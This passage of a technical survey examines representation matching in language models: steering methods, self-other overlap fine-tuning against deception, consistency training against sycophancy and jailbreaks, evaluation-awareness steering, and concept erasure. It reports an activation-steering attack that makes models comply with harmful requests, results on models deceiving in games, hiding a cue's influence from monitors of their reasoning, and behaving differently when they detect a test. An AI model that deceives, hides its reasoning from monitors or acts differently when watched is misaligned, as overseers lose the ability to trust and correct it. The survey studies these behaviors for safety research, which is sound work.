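| DeepSeek 7B | 4.3 / 18.6 | 2.2 / 11.1 | 2.3 / 12.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.9 / 25.2 | 2.3 / 16.0 | 1.9 / 15.4 |

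LinEAS did much better than Linear-AcT on Gemma, slightly better on the two Qwen models and slightly worse on DeepSeek. On Gemma it also had twice as many parameters, so joint training may not be the only reason for its advantage there.

Rodríguez and colleagues also fine-tuned each model with reinforcement learning, using the toxicity classifier as the reward. Fine-tuning reduced toxicity more than LinEAS did on the harder prompts in all four models, leaving 6.6% of continuations toxic on Qwen 7B. The comparison favors the fine-tuned models because the same classifier was used to measure toxicity, but it suggests that matching left a good deal of toxic behavior in place.

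Another experiment suggests that much of the matching was unnecessary. A penalty on the size of the edits led LinEAS to leave most coordinates unchanged. On Qwen 7B, editing about 1% of the coordinates reduced toxicity roughly as much as editing nearly all of them, and the model scored higher on general tests.

Low toxicity can also be a sign that the model has stopped working. When Rodríguez and colleagues added a difference of means at every layer of DeepSeek, only 0.07% of its continuations were toxic, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.5 to over 1,000. Mean-AcT also shifts many layers but caused no such collapse in the earlier comparison, perhaps because its vectors account for the edits made in previous layers.

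Edits that match well on their own can also fail in combination. Rodríguez and colleagues learned separate edits for concepts such as "night" and "football". For a single concept, Linear-AcT succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 73% for LinEAS without the penalty. When the researchers applied two edits together, both concepts appeared in 1.3% of the texts with Linear-AcT and in 19% with the best version of LinEAS. Asking for both concepts in the prompt gave 17%.

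### Moving clusters

Toxic text includes insults, threats and obscenities, which might occupy different regions of activation space. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHaRS, a method designed for this case. CHaRS clusters the source and target activations and computes a transport plan, which specifies how much of each source cluster goes to each target cluster.

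CHaRS gives each source cluster its own displacement, from the cluster's center to a weighted average of the target centers it is matched with. It then shifts a new activation by a mixture of these displacements, giving more weight to nearby clusters. This can match both the overall mean and the positions of the clusters, but it doesn't constrain their shapes. When Abdullaev and colleagues also let the spread differ between clusters, results didn't improve.

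The main experiment makes models comply with harmful requests by moving the activations on those requests toward activations on harmless ones. Gemma-2-9B complied with 91% of the harmful requests under the ordinary steering vector and 98% under CHaRS. The attack is designed to exploit the extreme label shift between harmful and harmless requests.

The experiment also compared ways of pairing clusters. On Qwen2.5-7B with five clusters, compliance was 95% with the transport plan, 77% when each cluster went to its nearest neighbor, and 42% when every cluster went to all the others equally. With the best number of clusters for each method, the rates were 95%, 94% and 88%, compared with 91% for a single vector. The test had only 104 requests, so in this second comparison the transport plan beat nearest neighbors by one request and the single vector by four.

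CHaRS led to fewer toxic continuations than Linear-AcT in all three models tested. In Llama-3-8B, for example, 1.2% were toxic with CHaRS and 1.9% with Linear-AcT. But this comparison doesn't include the difference of means, so we can't tell from it whether the clusters caused the improvement.

### Moving individual activations

*DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026) computes a transport plan between individual activations. It steers robot models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. To slow the arm down, it uses activations collected from fast and slow movements to compute where each fast activation should go. During a task, it finds the stored fast activation nearest to the current one, looks up its destination, and moves the current activation some or all of the way there.

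A linear classifier distinguished activations for fast and slow arm movements almost perfectly in parts of the network, but steering along a fixed direction changed the arm's speed inconsistently. Attempts to speed the arm up and to slow it down often changed its speed in the same direction. Khayatan and colleagues describe speed as "linearly decodable but not linearly steerable". DiMaS changed the speed in the intended direction in both models they tested.

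They attribute the failure of the fixed direction to the different shapes of the two distributions, which no shift can make equal. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate this cause, because the difference-of-means baseline edited the part of the model that processes images and text, while DiMaS edited the part that generates movements. But a baseline that used regression to find the direction edited the same part as DiMaS, and it was also unreliable.

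Moving activations all the way to their destinations gave the closest match but made the robot fail more often, so Khayatan and colleagues moved them halfway by default. On longer tasks, moving them halfway slowed the arm and reduced the success rate from 96% to 90%. The failures probably occur because the destination comes from a different moment in a different attempt, so it encodes where the arm and the objects were at that moment as well as the right speed.

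### Does a closer match change behavior more?

None of these comparisons varies only the closeness of the match. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) comes closest, because it compares clustered maps with the difference of means on the same data, at the same layer and strength.

The study starts from an identity that Makarov proves for every transport plan. The average movement of the source clusters, weighted by their size, equals the target mean minus the source mean. In the one-coordinate example, the points 1 and 3 can serve as two source clusters, and −2 and 2 as two target clusters. The stretch moves the source clusters by −3 and −1, and the flip moves them by 1 and −5. A blurred plan that sends both clusters to the overall target mean moves them by −1 and −3. The average movement is −2 in all three cases.

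A clustered map can differ from the ordinary steering vector only if it gives nearby clusters more weight than their size would. The default toxicity settings in the published CHaRS code barely do this, and the average push differed from the difference of means by less than 3%. Makarov ran CHaRS and Mean-AcT at every layer of two models with about 2 billion parameters each. The two methods were statistically equivalent in all eight tests, with margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The runs also didn't reproduce the advantage of CHaRS over Linear-AcT on Gemma-2-2B.

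Makarov next built a map that does treat different activations differently. It uses 32 clusters of individual tokens and pushes each token mainly according to the nearest clusters. A second map, built from the same clusters, gives almost every token the same push, in a direction slightly different from the difference of means. The table shows how much less toxicity remained with each map than with the difference of means at the same strength.

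| Strength and model | Push depends on the token | Nearly constant push |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Gemma-2-2B | 16% less | 22% less |
| 2, Granite-3.1-2B | 29% less | 14% less |
| 3, Gemma-2-2B | 39% less | 30% less |
| 3, Granite-3.1-2B | 61% less | 29% less |

At strength 1, the token-dependent map left only 4% less toxicity on Gemma and 6% less on Granite, and neither difference was statistically significant. This result is the most relevant to matching because such a map is meant to bring the source activations onto the target at strength 1. The map has a clear advantage only at strengths that push activations well past the target.

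The nearly constant push also accounts for much of the advantage. On Gemma, it did better than the token-dependent map at strength 2, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two at either strength. On Granite, the token-dependent map was clearly better. Makarov concludes that a better single direction might work as well as many vectors. The token-dependent map pushed toxic words about as hard as the difference of means did, but pushed function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less, so it didn't work by singling out toxic words.

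The token-dependent map's gains at high strength don't come only from damaging the text. At strength 3, it had higher perplexity than the difference of means (17% higher on Granite). But the difference of means needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to reach the same toxicity. At equal toxicity, the token-dependent map had 7% lower perplexity on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite. Two other toxicity classifiers confirmed its advantage on Granite, but only one did on Gemma, and only at strength 3.

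The choice of transport plan mattered most for whether the text stayed coherent. With the blurrier plan from the CHaRS code, the token-dependent map produced repeated fragments at strength 3. At strength 2, toxicity on Granite was already 36% lower with this plan than with the sharper one, but broken text also gets lower toxicity scores.

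## Does fine-tuning a model to match representations change what it does?

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model produces the matched activations by itself. Carauleanu and colleagues tried to reduce deception this way with self-other overlap fine-tuning, the method they tested on the burglar scenario. The idea comes from brain studies, which found that responses to one's own distress and to other people's overlap more in unusually altruistic people and less in people with psychopathic traits.

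### Making "Bob" look like "you"

In the main test, the prompt places the model in a house with a burglar named Bob. One room contains a cheap object, such as a plastic fork, and another contains an expensive one, such as an espresso machine. The prompt tells the model which object is in each room, but Bob doesn't know. It gives the model the same goal as Bob, to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks where that object is. The model has to answer which room it would point him to, and naming the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

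The training data consist of pairs of unfinished prompts. In one prompt of each pair, "you" intend to steal an item, and the text ends just before naming the room to recommend "to yourself". The other prompt replaces "you" and "yourself" with "Bob". Neither includes an answer, so the model is never trained on a truthful reply. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two prompts' activations at the output of one attention module, in layer 19 of Mistral 7B, layer 20 of Gemma 27B and layer 57 of CalmeRys 78B.

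The language-model experiments trained only on the matching loss, so the layers after the matched one kept their original weights, and any new behavior had to come from the activations they received. The loss is also symmetric. It falls equally whether the "you" activations move toward the "Bob" activations or the reverse, so it doesn't specify which behavior should carry over.

Carauleanu and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds and tested each resulting model on 250 versions of the scenario. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

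| Model | Before training | With a prompt to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

The models lost little general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Mistral stayed at 7.3, Gemma fell from 8.8 to 8.4, and CalmeRys fell from 9.0 to 8.5.

### Did the overlap cause the change?

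If overlap explains the result, activations should have become more alike in the models that became less deceptive. Carauleanu and colleagues measured this on 52 prompt pairs worded like the test question. The squared difference, averaged over the MLP layers, fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys. In Gemma it stayed at 0.527, although deceptive answers nearly disappeared.

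They then measured Gemma's attention layers, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67. Attention is reasonable to measure because the loss acts on an attention module. But the result only weakly supports the explanation, because they measured attention only after the first measure showed no change, and they report this figure only for Gemma.

None of the differences came close to zero. Mistral's fell by only 27%, which guarantees almost nothing about behavior. The later layers may have used the part of the difference that disappeared, but an average over thousands of coordinates can't show whether they did.

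An earlier workshop version of the study makes the role of the activations harder to interpret. In that version, Carauleanu and colleagues matched Mistral's next-token scores on the two prompts and left the internal activations out of the loss. Deceptive answers fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, and the internal difference fell from 0.107 to 0.048. Matching outputs brought the activations closer together than matching activations did in the later version, and left about the same amount of deception. The different starting rates (95.2% in the workshop version and 73.6% in the later one) suggest that the test setups were not identical, so I wouldn't read much into the small gap between the final rates of 15.9% and 17.3%.

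The study also lacks a control that trains the same model on pairs unrelated to self and other, so some of the effect could come from simply disturbing a middle layer.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did include a control in *VALCON*, but they studied a different problem, so their work does not replicate the deception result. In their tests, a model writes an example that should comply with or violate some ethical principle, and later judges the example without seeing the earlier conversation. Its verdict often contradicts what it set out to write. They added a self-other overlap term to ordinary fine-tuning and compared the result with the same weighted training without that term. Accuracy on the violating examples was 19.4 percentage points higher with the term in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, 3.4 points higher in Llama-3-8B, and only 0.3 points higher in a 1.7-billion-parameter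 Qwen model. The overlap term can therefore improve accuracy, but how much depends heavily on the model.

### More honest, or a new answer to one question?

The training prompts closely resemble the question at the end of the burglar scenario, so the models may have learned only to answer that question differently. To test this, Carauleanu and colleagues changed Bob's name, the stated goal and the wording of the question, alone and together, in all seven combinations. Across these variations, fine-tuning reduced average deception from 57% to 12% in Mistral, from 98% to 10% in Gemma and from 100% to under 1% in CalmeRys.

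They also wrote two new scenarios. In "Treasure Hunt", Bob asks for a hint about where the treasure is, and in "Escape Room", he asks which room might have the key.

| Model | Treasure Hunt, before | Treasure Hunt, after | Escape Room, before | Escape Room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 100 | 0 | 98.8 | 6.6 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 99.6 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |

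In the two larger models, the change clearly extends beyond the original wording. In Mistral, whether it does depends on the scenario, and two versions of the training that worked about equally well on the burglar question carried over to different scenarios. The workshop version cut Mistral's deception from 98.4% to 57.8% in Treasure Hunt, but only from 100% to 94.6% in Escape Room.

A model that could no longer tell itself from Bob would also stop deceiving him, but it would be much less useful. The "Perspectives" test checks whether the model can still make this distinction. The model and Bob each find the same kind of object in a different room, and a game-show host asks where Bob thinks the object is. Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time, before and after training, and CalmeRys fell only from 100% to 95.2%. This is good evidence that the models can still represent what Bob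 knows, unless they pass for a simpler reason.

In every scenario template in the paper, the room with the cheap object is named first and the honest answer is the room named last. The correct answer in Perspectives is also the room named last. A model that had simply learned to pick the last room would look honest in all of these tests. Mistral failed on Treasure Hunt, so this can't fully explain its results, but it could explain much of the other two models' success. Swapping the order of the rooms in half the tests would settle the question.

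Another possibility is that the model now gives Bob the answer it would give itself, which is the aim of the training. A thief who wants the espresso machine would send itself to the dining room, and the dining room is also the honest answer to Bob. The two answers match only because Bob asks about the item the thief wants. If Bob asked where the plastic fork is, the honest answer would be the bedroom, but the thief would still send itself to the dining room. None of the scenarios includes such a question.

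Mistral's explanations also leave room for doubt. In one example, the trained model correctly directs Bob to the dining room and then adds, "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others." The answer is now truthful, but the model still describes the situation as a deception. Gemma and CalmeRys had to reply with only the name of a room, so their answers can't show whether they do the same.

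On their website, Carauleanu and colleagues describe the result as "genuine alignment" in how a model processes information about itself and others, not just a surface change in behavior. The experiments do show that matching changed what the models did, because the evidence is the models' answers and not a probe. The experiments don't yet show that the models became more honest in general, and Carauleanu and colleagues say they don't claim this for all forms of deception.

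Critics argue that a sufficiently capable model would recognize that it is distinct from other people and could choose to undo the overlap. Defenders reply that the training at least doesn't reward good-looking behavior, which a scheming model could fake. No experiment has yet shown which side is right. Carauleanu and colleagues leave tests on models that conceal their intentions over long periods to future work.

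### An agent that stops reacting to its rival

A second experiment in the same study used small agents that move around a plane. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent can't tell them apart, so it follows the blue one, and it gets trapped if it reaches the fake landmark. Carauleanu and colleagues first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one there. They then trained the blue agent for another 10,000 episodes with the same reward plus an overlap loss.

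They took the "self" activations from moments when the red agent was out of sight, and the "other" activations from the same observations, altered so that the red agent appeared to be nearby. The loss penalized the difference between the two in both hidden layers, plus any departure from the velocity the deceptive agent would have chosen. Afterwards, the blue agent moved much more like an agent trained without any incentive to deceive than like the original deceptive agent.

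The match itself explains this result well, because if the last hidden layer is the same whether or not the red agent is nearby, the blue agent moves the same way in both cases and can't lure anyone. The match removes a real cause of the deception, but a blue agent that ignores the red one also can't wait for it or help it.

Deception stayed low even though the reward still favored it, which is some evidence against the worry that competing incentives would quickly undo the overlap. But the overlap loss stayed on throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if training continued on the reward alone.

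### Matching activations or matching answers

Pairwise matching suits sycophancy and jailbreaks better than it suits the burglar scenario. The right answer to a question stays the same when the user mentions a favorite answer, and a model should still refuse a harmful request when it is presented as role-play. Irpan and colleagues used such pairs to compare two kinds of training.

Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the output. The model answers the clean prompt, and then trains to give that same answer to the prompt with the misleading cue. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) works on the prompt alone. It minimizes

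average over layers and positions of |z(wrapped prompt) − z₀(clean prompt)|²,

where z₀ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. Unlike the overlap loss, this one has a direction, because the target can't move. It covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Training on all positions made the model's behavior diverge.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion and the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on the ClearHarm test.

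| Model | Sycophancy avoided: original | ACT | BCT | Jailbreaks succeeded: original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

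Matching activations clearly changed behavior. On sycophancy, it did about as well as matching answers, except on Gemini, where it had almost no effect. It helped much less on jailbreaks.

BCT's larger effect on jailbreaks came with more refusals of harmless requests. Across two sets of requests that look harmful but aren't, Gemini answered an average of about 94% before training, 88% after ACT and 76% after BCT. Training with both losses gave nearly the same results as BCT alone, perhaps because ACT's loss had a small weight.

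The most informative result on matching comes from Gemma 3 4B, for which Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses during the sycophancy training. BCT increased the distance between the activations on the clean and wrapped prompts, while ACT kept them close but barely improved the loss on the answers. Yet both methods raised sycophancy avoidance by 11 or 12 points. A developer who judged the two models by their activation distance would have concluded that BCT was making sycophancy worse.

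The activations may still have mattered. The distance adds up differences in every direction, including many that may not affect the answer, so it can grow while the differences that do affect the answer shrink. On Gemma 2 2B, overwriting the prompt's activations at every layer had a much larger effect than ACT (86% avoidance versus 64%). This gap is unsurprising because training reduces the difference without eliminating it, and ACT leaves the cue's tokens alone, so the reply can still attend to them.

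The same limitation may explain the jailbreak results. Some jailbreaks add text at the end of the prompt, which leaves ACT very few shared tokens to match. Irpan and colleagues expected this to weaken ACT, but it still reduced these attacks.

Both methods copy whatever the model does on the clean prompt. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean request and complied with the wrapped one. Without that filter, the same training could make a model consistently unsafe.

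### When the model stops mentioning the cue

Training a model to give the same full response with and without a cue also trains it not to mention the cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested whether this hides the cue's influence without removing it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B with BCT on one kind of misleading cue, then tested them on that cue and five others. They counted how often the response mentioned the cue on questions where the cue still switched the model to the suggested answer.

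BCT substantially lowered that share in both models, on the trained cue and on average across the new ones. A control trained on two copies of the clean prompt showed that the consistency objective caused the drop. However, training also changes which questions the cue can switch the answer to, so the shares before and after training come from different sets of questions. The cases left after training may be ones where the cue's influence was already harder to notice. The result is still worrying for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

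Their alternative matches only how often the model shows the unwanted behavior. Suppose it picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without. Each response to the prompt with the cue receives the reward

−(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40),

where T is 1 if the response picks the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. Picking it earns −0.21 and not picking it earns +0.14. The pressure disappears when the two rates are equal, and the reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning mentions.

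On the new cues, this method reduced switches toward the suggested answer as much as BCT did in Llama and more than BCT did in GPT OSS, where BCT produced no significant average reduction. It didn't significantly reduce mentions of any new cue in either model, but it reduced GPT OSS's mentions of the cue used in training. It also needs far more computation for each question because it uses 128 responses to each version of the prompt.

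Imran and colleagues argue that ACT should have the same problem as BCT, because activations also determine whether the model mentions the cue. This is plausible, but they ran the experiment only on BCT.

### Making a test look like deployment

Researchers also match representations to find out how a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations can separate test prompts from deployment prompts, and correctly classify current safety tests as tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score is misleading. Steering its activations on test prompts toward those on deployment prompts might remove the difference in behavior.

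Here, a successful match may make the model's behavior look worse. The correct label for each test is what the model would have done in deployment. Nobody knows these labels, just as nobody has the target labels in unsupervised domain adaptation.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, trained a probe on passages where a model's reasoning mentioned that the user might be testing it. They then adjusted the 800 rows of MLP weights most aligned with the probe's direction. On harmful requests from HarmBench, steering QwQ-32B away from test awareness reduced the share of responses that mentioned a possible test from 22.9% to zero, and steering toward it raised the share to 54.7%. Two other models changed in the same directions.

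The effect on harmful behavior was much less consistent. Steering toward awareness made the models carry out more harmful tasks in obviously hypothetical settings. When the settings included realistic details, steering toward awareness increased harmful behavior in some models, while steering away from it doubled harmful behavior in Qwen3-32B. So a model does not always behave more safely when it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

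The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a more worrying result from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features that had become more active during alignment training. When they suppressed features for "fake or suspicious content", the model was less likely to mention being tested and misbehaved more.

Steering can change a model's behavior simply by disturbing the model. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary credited to Smith, reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on the open-weight model GLM-5. Vectors built from unrelated contrasts, such as where a book is placed, changed the rate of blackmail as much as the vectors against test awareness did. If this result holds up, a rise in bad behavior after steering can't, without such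 controls, show that the model had been behaving well only because it recognized the test.

A model mentioning tests less often is also poor evidence that it no longer recognizes them. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when researchers asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

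To get a better signal, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognizes a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then tried to suppress the sign either by steering along the average difference between prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe deployment, or by adding a sentence to the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign.

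| Prompts | No change | Steered toward deployment | Told "deployment" | Told "not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 79.1 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real user chats) | 14.8 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

Steering nearly eliminated the sign where it was already rare, but had much less effect on exam questions, which are easy to recognize as a test. Adding one sentence to the prompt worked far better. Neither result proves that the model stopped recognizing tests, because it could still recognize them without writing the sign. Writing the sign is also harmless, so these results don't show how steering would affect dangerous behavior.

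Steering along this direction reduced the share of WildChat answers with the sign from 14.8% to 0.9%. But when Donnelly and colleagues used the same direction as a probe just before the model began its reasoning, it did no better than chance at predicting which of those prompts would produce the sign. In the robot models, by contrast, arm speed was easy to decode but hard to steer.

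## Does a silent probe mean that the information is gone or unused?

The robot arm and section sign examples showed that the direction that predicts a behavior may not be the one that controls it. So when a probe no longer detects information after an edit or fine-tuning, we still don't know whether another classifier could recover it from the activations or whether the readout uses it.

If no classifier of any kind can recover the information, the readout can't use it either. The *LEACE* paper notes that the failure of a limited family of classifiers supports the same conclusion only if that family is expressive enough relative to the model, and linear probes usually aren't.

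### A probe on one coordinate and a readout on another

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, that both track whether a request is harmful. Harmless requests sit at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (2, 2). The readout triggers a refusal when z₁ is above 1, whatever z₂ is, and the probe flags a request when z₂ is above 1. The two numbers are always equal on ordinary prompts, so no one can tell from ordinary data that the readout and the probe depend on different ones. The table shows what happens when a developer changes one or both numbers for harmful requests to match those for harmless requests.

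| Coordinate matched | Harmful requests move to | Probe | Model | Could a new probe tell harmful from harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | alarm | refuses | yes |
| z₂ | (2, 0) | silent | refuses | yes |
| z₁ | (0, 2) | alarm | complies | yes |
| Both | (0, 0) | silent | complies | no |

Matching z₂ silences the probe but doesn't change behavior, because the readout gives the same output for (2, 0) as for (2, 2). The information is still present in z₁, and the readout still uses it. Matching z₁ instead leaves the information in z₂, where the readout doesn't use it. Only matching both coordinates removes it.

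### Early evidence that information survives

By 2018, adversarial training was a popular way to remove information from a network's features, and some researchers reported only how badly the adversary did. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) checked whether the adversary's failure meant that the information was gone.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network on 166,000 tweets to predict whether the emojis removed from each tweet were positive or negative. They wanted its features to reveal nothing about the author's race, which they labeled largely by dialect. Half of the tweets came from each group, so a random guess would be right 50% of the time. When they trained the network without an adversary to remove information about race, a new classifier identified the group from the network's features with 64.5% accuracy.

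Elazar and Goldberg then added an adversary through a gradient reversal layer, as in DANN. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. But when they froze the features and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets, its accuracy was 56.0%. On tweets that the adversarial training had not used, it was 59.7%.

Adversarial training had therefore removed some of the information, but the adversary's accuracy suggested that it had removed all of it. The adversary probably did worse than the new classifier because it was trained on features that changed at every training step, while the new classifier was trained on fixed features. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because new classifiers also beat chance on the data used for the adversarial training.

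Strengthening the adversary helped only in some cases. A larger adversary didn't hide race any better in the emoji task. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but the network could no longer learn to predict the emojis with ten.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found a similar problem in word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector lies along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". One method set this measure to zero for words that aren't inherently gendered. Another trained new vectors with most of the gender information in a single coordinate, which users could drop.

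Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest original male bias and the 500 with the strongest original female bias, and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words with the edited vectors, down from 99.9% before the edit, and for 85.6% with the newly trained vectors. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the gender association of 4,000 others, with 88.9% accuracy on the edited vectors and 96.5% on the newly trained ones.

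The word "nurse" shows why this happens. After the edit, its vector is no closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most words, so words with the same bias stay together. The direction from "she" to "he" was a good measure of gender bias, but it was only part of that bias.

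### What later erasure methods fixed

Later methods stop new linear probes as well as the original one from succeeding. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from Ravfogel and colleagues, trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common answer. LEACE reaches guardedness in a single step and usually deletes far fewer directions, at most 11 for a property with 12 classes.

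In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase an attribute, such as high cheekbones, from the features that four image models computed from photographs of celebrities. They then tried to recover the attribute and measured their success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random example with the attribute higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

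A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit LEACE, as the theorem guarantees. On new images, where the averages no longer match exactly, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554 across image models. A small nonlinear network scored between 0.863 and 0.903. After LEACE, linear probes could barely detect the attribute, but most of the information about it remained in the representations.

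Linear information can also survive within subgroups. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays from a hospital that might want to share image features for diagnosing a collapsed lung without revealing which patients had a chest tube. In their data, 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one.

Suppose a linear score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for other images, whether or not there is a tube. It then averages 0.88 over all images with a tube and 0.11 over all images without one. LEACE requires these averages to be equal. To still separate the diagnoses as well as before, the score must be 0.77 lower for images with a tube than for images with the same diagnosis and no tube. A linear probe then can't detect the tube across all patients, but it can among patients with the same diagnosis.

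He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever the erased property is associated with the task. If the property is hidden from linear probes both overall and within each diagnosis, the features also lose the linear signal for the diagnosis. Label shift created a similar conflict between matching features and answering correctly.

In their experiment, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for diagnosing a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, but lowered a nonlinear classifier's only from 0.918 to 0.897. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. A version of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis raised the linear classifier's AUROC to 0.865 and barely changed the attacker's, which was 0.767.

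### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

These experiments tested whether a classifier could recover information, not whether the original model used it. The emoji network, for example, may have ignored the traces of race in its features. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that tests whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the activations and measuring how much the model's output changes.

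"Amnesic Probing" studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. It used INLP to delete a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, then passed the result to the original word-prediction layer. Two controls help interpret a drop in accuracy. The first deletes as many random directions as INLP removed, to measure the damage from losing dimensions of any kind. The second gives the deleted property back as an extra input and retrains the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage.

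BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
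| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could easily decode both coarse parts of speech and where phrases start and end. Deleting the phrase information did no harm, but deleting the parts of speech lowered the model's accuracy by 32 percentage points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deleting them, although six properties are too few to establish much.

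The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage as deleting the directions INLP had found. Restoring the property raised accuracy to only 73.8%, so the edit must have removed other useful information.

The finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries applies only to its last layer and to inputs in which the word to be predicted is visible. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's original training, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Deleting phrase boundaries from the middle layers harmed predictions more. The last layer may still hold information that the model has already used.

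Deleted information can also reappear in later layers. Using unmasked input, Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, then trained probes on the layers after it. These probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The deletion method, INLP, removes only what linear classifiers can find, and later layers can turn the remaining nonlinear information back into a linear form. A silent probe at one layer is therefore weak evidence that later layers lack the information.

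### Ignored directions and dormant pathways

Amnesic probing can also mislead because deleting a property can create activations that the model never produces naturally. The readout may then produce a different output because the activations are unusual, even if it never used the property. Deleting random directions is only a partial control, since it may move the activations less far from their usual range.

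Grant and colleagues distinguish between changes that the readout ignores and changes that activate unused parts of it. They define the *behavioral null-space* of a readout h, for a given set of activations, as all the changes v for which

h(z + v) = h(z) for every activation z in the set.

In the refusal example, every change to z₂ alone is in this space. A probe that depends only on directions in this space can go silent, or raise an alarm, without any change in the model's behavior.

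A readout can also ignore some changes along a direction it uses. If it depends only on whether z₁ is positive, moving z₁ from 1 to 3 has no effect, but moving it from 1 to −1 does. Whether a change is harmless depends on what a researcher wants to show. A change that doesn't affect the output may still alter what a middle layer of the readout computes, which could mislead someone studying that layer.

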